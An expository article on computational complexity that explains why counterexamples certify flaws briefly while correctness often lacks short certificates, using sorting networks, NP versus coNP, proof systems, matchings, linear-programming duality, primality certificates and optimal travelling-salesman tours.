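# Why Flaws Have Short Certificates and Correctness Usually Does Not

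## What a certificate is, and the two sides of a correctness claim

A correctness claim states that every case in some range meets a requirement. Two examples are "this program returns the right answer on every input" and "this circuit adds any two 64-bit numbers correctly". A flaw is a case that violates the requirement, and one flaw makes the whole claim false. Once found, a flaw can be written down as a counterexample, which is often short enough for someone else to check quickly. Nobody knows a general method for writing an equally short proof that no flaw exists. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has exact terms for this asymmetry. Logicians, people who verify software, and people who must decide whether to approve an AI system's output also encounter it in different forms.

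The simplest correctness claims have the form "for all x of length n, R(x)", where x is a string of n bits and R is a requirement that a computer can test quickly on any single x. The negation is "there is an x of length n for which R(x) fails", and one such x is enough to prove it. Proving the original claim by testing requires checking all 2ⁿ strings, because R could hold for 2ⁿ − 1 of them and still fail on the last one.

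### Checkers, certificates and "short"

A checker is a fast, fixed procedure that reads a claim and an additional string, then accepts or rejects. The string is a certificate if it lets the checker confirm the claim without redoing the search that produced the string. A counterexample is a certificate of a flaw because the checker can confirm the failure by running R on it.

A checker must meet two conditions. For every true claim of the kind it handles, there must be some string that makes it accept. For every false claim, it must reject all strings, including any written to fool it. The checker's verdict is therefore equally reliable whether a certificate comes from a lucky guess, a year of supercomputer time or someone with a reason to lie.

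"Short" means that the certificate for a claim of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, in length, and "fast" means that the checker's running time has the same kind of limit. Mathematicians call such a bound polynomial. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Going from n = 100 to n = 101 adds about 3 percent to n³ and doubles 2ⁿ. The convention is crude, since n⁵⁰ also counts as short and nobody could write out a certificate of that length for n = 100, but it makes the distinction needed here, between certificates that grow at a manageable rate and a list of all cases.

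Three classes of yes-or-no questions follow from these notions:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time with no certificate at all.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a checker can confirm in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such certificates.

Some of the numbers −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8 add up to zero, and the selection −3, −2, 5 certifies this. If the 5 is changed to a 6, no selection adds up to zero. The obvious way to prove that is to check all 31 non-empty selections, and a list of 100 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 of them. The question "do some of these numbers add up to zero?" is in NP. The question "do no selections from this list add up to zero?" is in coNP, and it is the same question with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

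For correctness claims of the form above, "does this thing have a flaw?" is in NP, and "is this thing free of flaws?" is in coNP. Every question in P belongs to both classes, because a checker that can compute the answer can ignore the certificate. The definition of coNP doesn't require short certificates for "yes" answers, but some coNP questions have them, so knowing that a question is in coNP does not show that correctness is hard to certify.

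### A sorting network on four wires

Sorting networks illustrate all of this. A comparator network has n parallel wires, each carrying one value, and a fixed sequence of comparators. The comparator (i, j), with i smaller than j, compares the values on wires i and j and puts the smaller one on wire i and the larger one on wire j. The network is a sorting network if every possible input comes out in ascending order. The sequence of comparisons never depends on the data, which makes such networks easy to build in hardware. Fonollosa (2018), in *SAT encodings for sorting networks, single-exception sorting networks and ϵ-halvers*, lists graphics processors and secure multi-party computation among their uses.

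A comparator network has four wires and applies the comparators (1,3), (2,4), (1,2), (3,4), (2,3), in that order. The correctness claim is that this network sorts every input. On the input 1010 it runs as follows.

| After | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 | Wire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2,4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3,4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
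| (2,3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output 0011 is in order. Without the last comparator, the run stops one row earlier, at 0101, which is out of order because a 1 comes before a 0. The four-bit input 1010 is therefore a complete counterexample to the claim that the shortened network sorts. Anyone can check it by repeating four comparisons and looking at the result.

Testing only zeros and ones, as above, is enough even when the network must sort other numbers. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every string of zeros and ones sorts every input. Suppose a network fails on some numbers, so that a larger value a comes out ahead of a smaller value b. Changing every input value of a or more to 1 and every value below a to 0 never reverses the order of two values. Since a comparator only takes a minimum and a maximum, it puts the ones and zeros where it put the numbers they stand for. At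 the end a 1 is where a was and a 0 is where b was, so the network also fails on a string of zeros and ones. For instance, the shortened network turns 4, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, with the 3 ahead of the 2. Writing 1 for every value of 3 or more and 0 for the rest turns the input into 1010 and the output into 0101, the counterexample already found.

The principle lets one test 2ⁿ strings instead of all n! orderings of n different values, as *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) points out. For ten wires, the number of tests falls from 3,628,800 to 1,024. The n + 1 strings that are already in order need no test, because a comparator never disturbs them. That leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 tests, or 11 for four wires. Parberry's *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* (1991) gives this number as sufficient.

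### What would certify the intact network

Running the intact network on all 11 unsorted strings certifies that it sorts, and for four wires this takes a few minutes with a pencil. A smaller set of tests can miss a flaw. The shortened network sorts nine of the 11 strings correctly and fails only on 1010 and 0101, so a tester who tried only the other nine would have approved it.

Chung and Ravikumar's *Bounds on the size of test sets for sorting and related networks* (1990) examines how many tests such a certificate needs. Parberry states the decisive fact and credits the construction behind it to them. For every unsorted 0/1 string, on any number of wires, some network sorts all the other strings and fails only on that one. Computer scientists call these single-exception sorting networks. With three wires there are four unsorted strings, and two comparators are enough to build such a network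 for each.

| Comparators, in order | The only string it fails on | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| (2,3), (1,2) | 100 | 010 |
| (1,3), (1,2) | 010 | 010 |
| (1,3), (2,3) | 101 | 101 |
| (1,2), (2,3) | 110 | 101 |

Suppose a certificate for a three-wire network consists only of tests and omits one unsorted string, say 010. A correct network passes every test, but so does the network (1,3), (1,2), which leaves 010 unsorted. Because the results are identical, a checker that relies only on them must either reject the correct network or accept the flawed one. The same argument applies to any omitted unsorted string and any number of wires. A certificate made only of tests for an n-wire network therefore needs all 2ⁿ − n − 1 unsorted strings. That is 11 for four wires, 1,048,555 for twenty, and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

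The flawed networks also don't have to be long or odd-looking, so a tester can't rely on those signs to spot them. The usual measure of a network's speed is its depth, the number of layers when comparators that share no wire work at the same time; the four-wire example has depth 3. Parberry (1990), in *Single-exception sorting networks and the computational complexity of optimal sorting network verification*, built single-exception networks, which fail on exactly one string, on n wires that are at most 2⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 2 layers deeper than the shallowest sorting network on n − 1 wires. At a hundred wires, that allows 16 extra layers. He also conjectured that the shallowest single-exception network on n wires is exactly as deep as the shallowest correct one. Fonollosa tested this by computer search for up to ten wires and found the conjecture true for four wires and for six to ten. It fails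 at five, where the flawed network can be one layer shallower, and in the trivial cases of two and three.

The bound applies only to a checker that learns nothing about a network except how it performed on certain inputs. A checker may also read the list of comparators and follow an argument about it. For the four-wire network, such an argument takes one sentence: the first four comparators bring the smallest value to wire 1 and the largest to wire 4, and the last one orders the two that remain. The count of tests has no bearing on whether such arguments can always stay short.

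### Finding, confirming and certifying absence

People often conflate three different tasks when they say that flaws are "easier" than correctness. A network on a hundred wires shows how the tasks differ.

Confirming a flaw means checking a counterexample that someone has already supplied. A simple network that works like bubble sort uses 4,950 comparators on 100 wires. To confirm a flaw in a network of that size, a checker reads 100 bits, makes 4,950 comparisons and looks for a 1 ahead of a 0 in the output. A computer does this in far less than a second.

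Finding the flaw can be much harder than confirming it. If the network fails on only one string, a random test hits that string with a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A machine running a billion tests a second would need some 40 trillion years to test every string. A method that uses the layout of the comparators may be far faster, but the existence of a short counterexample does not guarantee a quick way to find it. Whether certificates that are short and quick to check can always be found quickly is the open question of whether P equals NP, and most complexity theorists expect the answer to be no.

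Failing to find a flaw does not certify that there is none. A trillion tests of the hundred-wire network without a failure cover less than one part in 10¹⁸ of the cases. They may be good evidence of correctness if flaws usually show up on many inputs at once, as they often do in practice. But a network that fails on only one input would almost surely pass the same tests, and a certificate has to rule out that network too.

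### One output and all behaviour

"The network works" can mean that it sorted one particular list or that it sorts every possible list. The first claim is much easier to check. Comparators only move values around, so the output must contain the right values, and we only need to compare each one with its neighbour, which takes 99 comparisons for a hundred wires. Parberry observes that running a given network on a given input takes time polynomial in the number of comparators, so the claim about one run is in P. The claim about all inputs is in coNP, and he proves that it is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any question in that class.

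A buyer who checks every output can use a network that nobody has certified. If it is a single-exception network, the check will catch the bad list when it comes, and the buyer will have to sort that list some other way. This works when someone can test each output before relying on it and has time to recover from a failure. It does not help a buyer who must decide today whether to wire the network into a machine that will run unattended, because that decision depends on lists that have not arrived yet.

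The number of things delivered does not show which kind of claim is being made. The engineer who designed the network also delivered a single output, a list of comparators, which must sort every input. Similarly, approving a single program, protocol or plan is a claim about every case in which it will be used.

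## The NP versus coNP question

A one-sentence argument could replace all 11 tests of the four-wire sorting network. The NP versus coNP question is whether short certificates like this always exist, meaning that for each quickly testable requirement R, some checker has a short certificate for every true claim of the form "for all x of length n, R(x)". The certificate may be a list of tests, a logical argument, a table of numbers or something in a format nobody has invented yet.

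If the answer is yes, every question in coNP is also in NP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" then shows that every question in NP is also in coNP, so the two classes are equal. Nobody has proved either answer, but most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ.

### Satisfiability and unsatisfiability

A propositional formula combines variables, each true or false, with "and", "or" and "not". It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b)" is unsatisfiable. Each part in brackets is a clause, which is one or more variables or negated variables joined by "or". The last clause requires b to be false, so the first requires a to be true and the second requires a to be false.

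A satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable, so satisfiability is in NP and unsatisfiability is in coNP. Unsatisfiability is also coNP-complete, which means a computer can translate any coNP question into it in polynomial time without changing the answer.

The sorting network shows how the translation works. On zeros and ones, a comparator puts the "and" of its two inputs on one wire and the "or" on the other. We give every value in the network its own variable. If z stands for "x or y", the clauses (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z) force z to take the right value, and three similar clauses do this for "and". The five comparators have ten outputs, which need 30 clauses. Seven more clauses, with three new variables, require that a 1 comes directly before a 0 somewhere in the final output. The formula has 17 variables and 37 clauses, and an assignment that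 satisfies it describes a run of the network that ends out of order. The intact network has no such run, so its formula is unsatisfiable. Without the last comparator, the formula has 15 variables and 31 clauses, and the run on 1010 satisfies it.

By the Cook–Levin theorem of the early 1970s, any other polynomial-time test also consists of simple steps that clauses can describe. According to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026), the most efficient known version of the theorem turns a computation of t steps into a formula with at most a constant times t log t variables and clauses. Short certificates of unsatisfiability would therefore give short certificates for every coNP claim, because the checker could translate the claim into a formula itself and then read the certificate for that formula.

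Parberry proved that verifying sorting networks is coNP-complete, so any formula can be translated into a network that sorts exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If all correct sorting networks had short certificates, so would every other true coNP claim.

### The relation to P versus NP

If P = NP, then NP = coNP. The opposite of any coNP question is in NP, and so in P by assumption. Swapping the two outputs of a polynomial-time algorithm for the opposite question gives one for the coNP question, which is therefore also in P, and so in NP. A proof that NP differs from coNP would thus also prove that P differs from NP.

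The same exchange doesn't work on a checker, because a checker that rejects one certificate might still accept another for the same input.

Nobody has proved the converse, that NP and coNP must differ if P and NP do. If P ≠ NP, some certificates are hard to find, but they could still exist for both answers to every question. Every correct network would then have a short certificate, but no fast general method would find it. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions in a single step. For machines with access to this oracle, NP equals coNP but P still differs from NP. Many standard proof techniques work equally well with and without an oracle, so they cannot prove the converse.

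### The Cook–Reckhow theorem

In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow restated the question in terms of proofs. A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, so its negation is unsatisfiable. Cook and Reckhow defined a proof system as a checker that accepts at least one proof of every tautology and no proof of any other formula, and that runs in time polynomial in the combined length of the formula and the proof. The definition allows any form of proof that meets these conditions, including truth tables, which have 2ⁿ rows for n variables, and deductions that follow the rules in a logic textbook.

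Their theorem is that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies. In outline, the proof has two halves:

- Suppose a proof system has a proof of length at most nᵏ, for some fixed k, of every tautology of length n. Those proofs are short certificates, so the question "is this a tautology?" is in NP. That question is coNP-complete, because negating a formula turns it into the question of unsatisfiability. Every coNP question is therefore in NP, and the classes are equal.
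- Suppose NP = coNP. The question "is this a tautology?" is in coNP, and so in NP, which means that a checker with short certificates exists for it. That checker is itself a proof system with short proofs.

The definition of a proof system is broad enough to include ordinary mathematics. Let a proof of a formula be a derivation, from the usual axioms of set theory, that the formula is a tautology. If the axioms are consistent, this is a proof system. So if NP ≠ coNP, no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest such derivations, even though they may use any theorem in mathematics. Adding axioms gives another proof system with the same limitation, as long as the whole stays consistent. Researchers have proved that certain weaker systems lack short proofs of some tautologies, but a result about one system does not settle the question for any stronger one.

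### What a proof of NP ≠ coNP would leave open

If NP ≠ coNP, then for any checker for unsatisfiability and any polynomial bound on certificate length, some unsatisfiable formula has no certificate within the bound. There must be infinitely many such formulas, because if there were only finitely many, the checker could be modified to store them in a table and accept them without a certificate.

The table also shows why the conjecture does not identify any single claim as hard. Suppose a particular network with a hundred wires really does sort. A checker with this fact built in accepts the network with an empty certificate and never accepts a false claim. This checker satisfies the definition, though it is no use to a buyer who doubts the network, since the buyer would have to trust whoever built the checker. Hardness in this sense applies only to families of claims of growing size, and different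 checkers may fail on different members of a family. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from NP ≠ coNP that her own network lacks a short certificate.

The conjecture also doesn't imply that most claims are hard. It would still be true if, for each checker, the hard formulas were a vanishingly small fraction of those at each length and nobody ever encountered one in practice.

The conjecture also sets only a weak lower limit on certificate length. A length of n^(log log n) eventually exceeds any polynomial in n, but at n = 100, with logarithms to base 2, it is about 290,000 symbols, which is less than n³ = 1,000,000.

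### A sharper conjecture and its probable refutation

In 2016 Carmosino and colleagues proposed a much stronger statement, the nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis (NSETH), about tautologies that are an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of at most k variables or negated variables. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) states it this way: for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no checker can confirm all such tautologies in n variables within 2^((1 − ε)n) steps, whatever certificates it receives. A checker cannot read more symbols than it takes steps, so the limit applies to the length of the certificate too. If NSETH is true, certifying the hardest of these tautologies takes nearly as long as going through the whole truth table.

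Carmosino and colleagues used NSETH to argue that some problems are hard for reasons unrelated to satisfiability. One is 3-SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. They found an unusually fast way to certify "no" answers to 3-SUM. A sufficiently efficient deterministic reduction from satisfiability to 3-SUM would therefore make tautologies unusually fast to certify too, contradicting NSETH.

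The hypothesis is probably false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that refutes the older exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time for any fixed number of variables per clause as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), where O hides a constant factor, so the exponent is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows.

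If ETH is false, so is NSETH. The negation of one of NSETH's tautologies is an unsatisfiable formula with at most k variables per clause, and the new algorithms recognise such formulas. Each of these algorithms is a checker that needs no certificate. Whatever k is, it takes fewer than 2^(n/2) steps for large n, so no k meets NSETH's requirement for ε = 1/2.

This depends on the algorithms being correct. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* that the proof checker Lean has confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's bound that still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were organising an independent review. Brunner and colleagues, like Strassle and Subercaseaux, already treat the refutation as established.

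Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the saving beyond satisfiability. If a machine can confirm a flaw from a certificate in t steps, another machine can decide whether a flaw exists in 2^(O(t/√(log t))) steps without a certificate. When there is no flaw, a record of that computation certifies correctness. Every coNP claim therefore has a certificate somewhat shorter than a list of all cases, at least for very large t.

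Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement on trying all 2ⁿ assignments only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for anyone to write down. The algorithms may run faster than the proof guarantees, but the result as proved doesn't shorten any certificate that someone could use.

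If NSETH is false, that would still give a new lower bound on circuit size, a result that *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022) credits to Carmosino and colleagues. Some problems that can be solved in exponential time, given answers to NP questions in a single step, would need more than linearly many gates in series-parallel circuits, which have restricted wiring.

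NP ≠ coNP is a much weaker conjecture than NSETH, and the new algorithms are far from refuting it. That would require certificates of unsatisfiability of polynomial length, which is 2 raised to at most a constant times log n. The exponent for the new algorithms is still almost n. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on a hypothesis from 1990, under which satisfiability for formulas of length L takes more than 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps for every ε > 0. That hypothesis would imply P ≠ NP, but it limits only algorithms that work without certificates, so certificates of unsatisfiability could be short even if it is true.

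### What researchers believe, and what they have proved

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. He reported the third poll in a guest article for Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. In 2002, 61 percent of 100 respondents answered that P and NP differ, compared with 83 percent of 152 in 2012 and 88 percent of 124 in 2019. Some of the rise may come from the format, since Gasarch switched to an online form in the last round and nobody answered "don't know", whereas 22 percent had in 2002. The figures are only indirect evidence about certificates, because someone can consistently believe both that P ≠ NP and that NP = coNP.

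Gasarch also asked those who believed P ≠ NP how they would bet if three eminent theorists told them the problem had been solved, but not which way. Of 89 respondents, 17 would bet on P = NP. Gasarch would too, because a clever algorithm could turn up overnight, while he sees no progress towards a proof that none exists. The same imbalance may affect amateur attempts. Ken (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, counted 62 claims that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP in a list of 116 purported solutions. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine a single method that works than to rule out infinitely many.

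ETH is a widely used conjecture that recently failed. Hundreds of studies rely on it, according to an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The refutation at first surprised Paturi, while Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis publicly for years, felt vindicated. As with ETH, the main evidence for NP ≠ coNP is a lack of success in refuting it, since decades of work have produced no short certificates of unsatisfiability. But a small saving in the exponent was enough to refute ETH, which specified a precise rate of growth. Refuting NP ≠ coNP would take an enormous saving, so the failure of ETH is only weak evidence against NP ≠ coNP.

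The conjecture remained open in December 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Gasarch writes with Lance Fortnow, describes P versus NP as unsolved and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. A proof of NP ≠ coNP would have settled P versus NP. A proof of NP = coNP would not, but no accepted proof of that has appeared either.

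Other experts are more hopeful about P versus NP. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. Lean has checked Anthropic's proof, but no human mathematician had done so, according to a company statement quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson responded that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle whether every correct sorting network has a short certificate.

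## Correctness claims that do have short certificates

Many claims of the form "for all x, R(x)" have short certificates whether or not NP equals coNP. They answer questions in NP ∩ coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose correct answer has a short certificate, whether that answer is yes or no.

Mathematicians studied such questions before the names NP and coNP existed. In 1965 Jack Edmonds imagined a supervisor who wants an assistant to bring both an answer and information that makes the answer easy to verify. Edmonds called a theorem that guarantees such information a good characterisation. Typically, the theorem shows that no object of one kind exists exactly when an object of another kind does, and the second object is the certificate.

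### A largest matching

A ward has four nurses and four shifts. Ana can work Monday, Wednesday or Thursday, Ben and Cal can each work Monday or Tuesday, and Dee can work only Tuesday. This is a bipartite graph because its points fall into two groups, nurses and shifts, and each of its eight edges joins a nurse to a shift. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoint, so here it is a rota in which each nurse has at most one shift and each shift has at most one nurse. Ana on Wednesday, Ben on Monday and Cal on Tuesday form a matching of three edges, which leaves Dee without a shift and Thursday without a nurse.

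No rota fills all four shifts, because every edge involves Ana, Monday or Tuesday. These three points are a vertex cover, meaning a set of points that touches every edge. A matching can use each of them only once, so it has at most three edges. Instead of going through the 70 ways of choosing four edges out of eight, the checker only has to confirm that each of the eight edges touches the cover, and that the cover and the matching are the same size.

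The same reasoning shows that a matching in any graph is never larger than a vertex cover of the same graph. By König's theorem, the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph are equally large. So every true claim that a bipartite graph has no larger matching can be certified by a vertex cover of the same size as the matching.

The theorem fails for other graphs. In a triangle the largest matching has one edge, but every cover needs two points. Edmonds found a certificate that works for all graphs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a labelling of the points with whole numbers. Each edge must either touch a point labelled 1 or join two points that share a label of 2 or more. If nᵢ points have label i, then no matching has more than n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + … edges, where the brackets mean rounding down. Labelling all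 three corners of the triangle 2 gives ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, the size of its largest matching. Edmonds proved that every graph has a labelling whose bound equals the size of its largest matching.

### A best production plan

A linear programme asks for the largest value of a weighted sum when other weighted sums must stay within limits. Suppose a bakery makes x₁ trays of bread and x₂ trays of cake. Bread takes 2 hours of oven time and 1 kilogram of butter per tray, and cake takes 1 hour and 3 kilograms. The bakery has 10 hours and 15 kilograms, and earns 4 on a tray of bread and 7 on a tray of cake. It wants to

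maximise 4x₁ + 7x₂ subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 15 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

Three trays of bread and four of cake earn 40. The bakery may also make fractions of a tray, so there are infinitely many other plans and nobody could test them all. Instead, we can add the first constraint to twice the second:

(2x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ + 3x₂) = 4x₁ + 7x₂ ≤ 10 + 2 × 15 = 40.

No plan earns more than 40, and the multipliers 1 and 2 certify it. They solve a second linear programme, called the dual, which looks for the multipliers that give the lowest bound. In general, if the original problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the dual is to minimise yᵀb subject to yᵀA ≥ cᵀ and y ≥ 0. Any x and y that meet these constraints satisfy

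cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

The first step holds because yᵀA ≥ cᵀ and x ≥ 0, and the second because Ax ≤ b and y ≥ 0. By strong duality, which is harder to prove, if both programmes have solutions that meet their constraints, some pair of these solutions makes the two ends equal. So if no better plan exists, there are multipliers whose bound proves it. These multipliers can be fractions with polynomially many digits, so the certificate is short.

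Commercial solvers calculate with rounded numbers and sometimes return wrong answers. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy in which the checker takes from the solver only the rows and columns of A that determine the solution, then recalculates x and y in exact fractions.

If the variables must be whole numbers, the two bounds may not meet. Under the constraint 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, the best whole-number value of x₁ + x₂ is 1, while the best bound from multipliers is 1.5.

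### A prime number

A number such as 47 is prime if no number from 2 to 46 divides it, so a single divisor would refute the claim that it is prime. The length of such a claim is the number of digits, and as this grows, trying every possible divisor soon becomes impossible. For a 100-digit number, even stopping at the square root leaves up to 10⁵⁰ candidates.

Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. He used the fact that an odd number n is prime exactly when some number g, called a primitive root, meets two conditions:

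- gⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n.
- For every prime q that divides n − 1, the power of g with exponent (n − 1)/q does not leave remainder 1.

Suppose g meets both conditions. The smallest positive k for which gᵏ leaves remainder 1 must divide n − 1, and the second condition rules out every smaller divisor, so k = n − 1. The powers g, g², …, gⁿ⁻¹ therefore leave n − 1 different remainders, which are all the numbers from 1 to n − 1. None of these shares a factor with n, because multiplying any of them by a suitable power of g gives remainder 1. So n has no divisor between 1 and itself. Conversely, every prime has a primitive root, which meets both conditions, so n is prime exactly when some g meets them.

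The checker also has to confirm that each q is prime, so the certificate includes a certificate for each odd q, and so on down to 2. The certificate for 47 has four rows.

| n | n − 1 | g | Remainders on division by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 2 × 23 | 5 | 5⁴⁶ → 1, 5²³ → 46, 5² → 25 |
| 23 | 2 × 11 | 5 | 5²² → 1, 5¹¹ → 22, 5² → 2 |
| 11 | 2 × 5 | 2 | 2¹⁰ → 1, 2⁵ → 10, 2² → 4 |
| 5 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2⁴ → 1, 2² → 4 |

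Repeated squaring keeps the arithmetic short. Modulo 47, the powers 5², 5⁴, 5⁸ and 5¹⁶ are 25, 14, 8 and 17, and multiplying 5¹⁶, 5⁴, 5² and 5 gives 5²³, which is 46. For a prime as small as 47, dividing by 2, 3 and 5 is quicker. The number of rows also stays small. Since n − 1 is even, the odd primes that need their own rows multiply to at most (n − 1)/2, so each row accounts for at least one binary digit of n. A 100-digit prime therefore needs at most 332 rows.

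Computers can now answer all three kinds of question in polynomial time without a certificate. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the method for primes in 2002. Nobody knows whether this is possible for everything in NP ∩ coNP. One possible exception is deciding whether n has a divisor between 2 and k. The prime factors of n, each with a Pratt certificate, prove either answer, but no known method for ordinary computers finds those factors in polynomial time.

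### Certifying algorithms

For every input x, a certifying algorithm returns an answer y and a certificate w. A separate checker reads all three, and if it accepts, the user can rely on y without trusting the program that produced it. The checker must read its own copy of x, because a faulty program could have altered the original.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote *Certifying Algorithms*, adopted this approach after a bug in LEDA, their software library. In 1991 the library gained a test for planarity, which checks whether a graph can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. The program implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them some days to find the mistake.

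The repaired program returns evidence for both answers. For a planar graph, it returns the order of the edges around each point. The checker uses this order to count the regions of the drawing and tests the count against Euler's formula. For a non-planar graph, the program returns a part of the graph that matches one of two small graphs, possibly with extra points along the edges. One small graph has five points, all joined to each other, and the other has two groups of three points, with every point joined to all three in the other group. Neither can be drawn on paper without edges crossing, and by Kuratowski's theorem every non-planar graph contains such a part.

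The user needs to know only why those two graphs have no planar drawing, not why Kuratowski's theorem is true. McConnell and colleagues observe that for many such theorems, it is easy to prove that the certificate supports the answer and hard to prove that a certificate always exists. If the second claim were false, the program would sometimes fail to produce an acceptable certificate, but the user would never accept a false answer.

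The checkers are also much smaller than the programs. LEDA's module for largest matchings has 280 lines and its checker has 26, while its planarity module has 900 and the checker has 130. But an accepted certificate shows that the output is correct for only one input. Claims about everything a program will do need other certificates, such as inductive invariants. Proofs attached to AI outputs also pair an untrusted producer with a small checker.

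### The shortest tour

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. A shorter tour refutes a claim of optimality, and checking it only requires confirming that no city is missing or repeated and adding up the distances. "No tour is shorter than this one" has the same logical form as "no matching is larger than this one", but nobody has found a counterpart of König's theorem for tours.

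A theorem giving every optimal tour a short certificate would prove that NP = coNP, just as short certificates for all correct sorting networks would. The question "is there a tour shorter than L?" is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and as hard as any question there, and an optimal tour of length L or more, together with its certificate, would prove a "no" answer. So the form of a claim does not settle whether it has a short certificate. The structure of bipartite graphs supplies one, but tours in general may lack a structure that does.

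Duality still gives a lower bound on the length of any tour. We give each pair of cities a variable that is 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if it doesn't, then allow fractions and require the variables at each city to add up to 2. Every tour meets these constraints, so any solution of the dual programme gives such a bound. Adding inequalities that all tours satisfy can raise it. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson raised the bound to the length of their tour of 49 cities in the United States, which proved that no tour was shorter, and the proof was short enough to check by hand.

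Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, certified a much larger tour, of length 142,382,641. With 18,312 added inequalities, the bound came within 963 units of that length. To close the gap, they divided all possible tours into non-overlapping groups and stored a dual solution for each. These solutions prove that every tour is longer than 142,382,640. Since all distances are whole numbers, no tour can be shorter than theirs.

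Solving the problem took over 136 CPU years (years of work for a single processor). The certificate is 32.2 megabytes, and the checker has 6,646 lines of code and took 568.9 hours to run. The University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* gives the solving time for the same type of processor that ran the check, so checking took about 1/2,100 of the processor time that solving did. Almost all the checking time went on 826 inequalities that matched no known pattern, because the checker had to solve a small travelling-salesman problem for each. Applegate and colleagues could have stored proofs for these too, which would have made the check faster but the certificate much longer.

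The record for an optimal tour on a road map dates from March 2025 and covers 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found the final tour within about a day of receiving the data. Proving it optimal took until March and brought the total computing time to roughly 44 CPU years. *korea81998 Computation* does not report how much computing time a separate check of the proof takes.

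The number of stops is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove that a tour is the shortest. The proof for 109,399 stars took 127.7 days of computing time, while the proof for 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years, and the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* describes the pub problem as much harder. For 250,000 stars, no tour has yet been proved shortest. The best tour in the University of Waterloo's *250,000 Stars* is 979,419.1 parsecs long and the best lower bound is 979,414.9, so a tour up to 4.2 parsecs shorter may exist.

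Some tours are easy to certify as shortest, no matter how many cities they include. If the cities are the corners of a convex polygon on a flat map, walking around its perimeter is the shortest tour. Any other order makes two legs cross, and replacing the crossing legs with two that don't cross shortens the trip. The checker only has to confirm that the polygon is convex and that the tour follows its perimeter.

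## True statements with only enormous proofs in a given proof system

Nobody knows whether every optimal tour has a short certificate of optimality. But for several specific proof systems, researchers have found families of true statements whose shortest proofs grow exponentially. Each of these results rules out one candidate for a system with short proofs of every tautology. Ruling out every proof system would prove that NP differs from coNP, by the Cook–Reckhow theorem.

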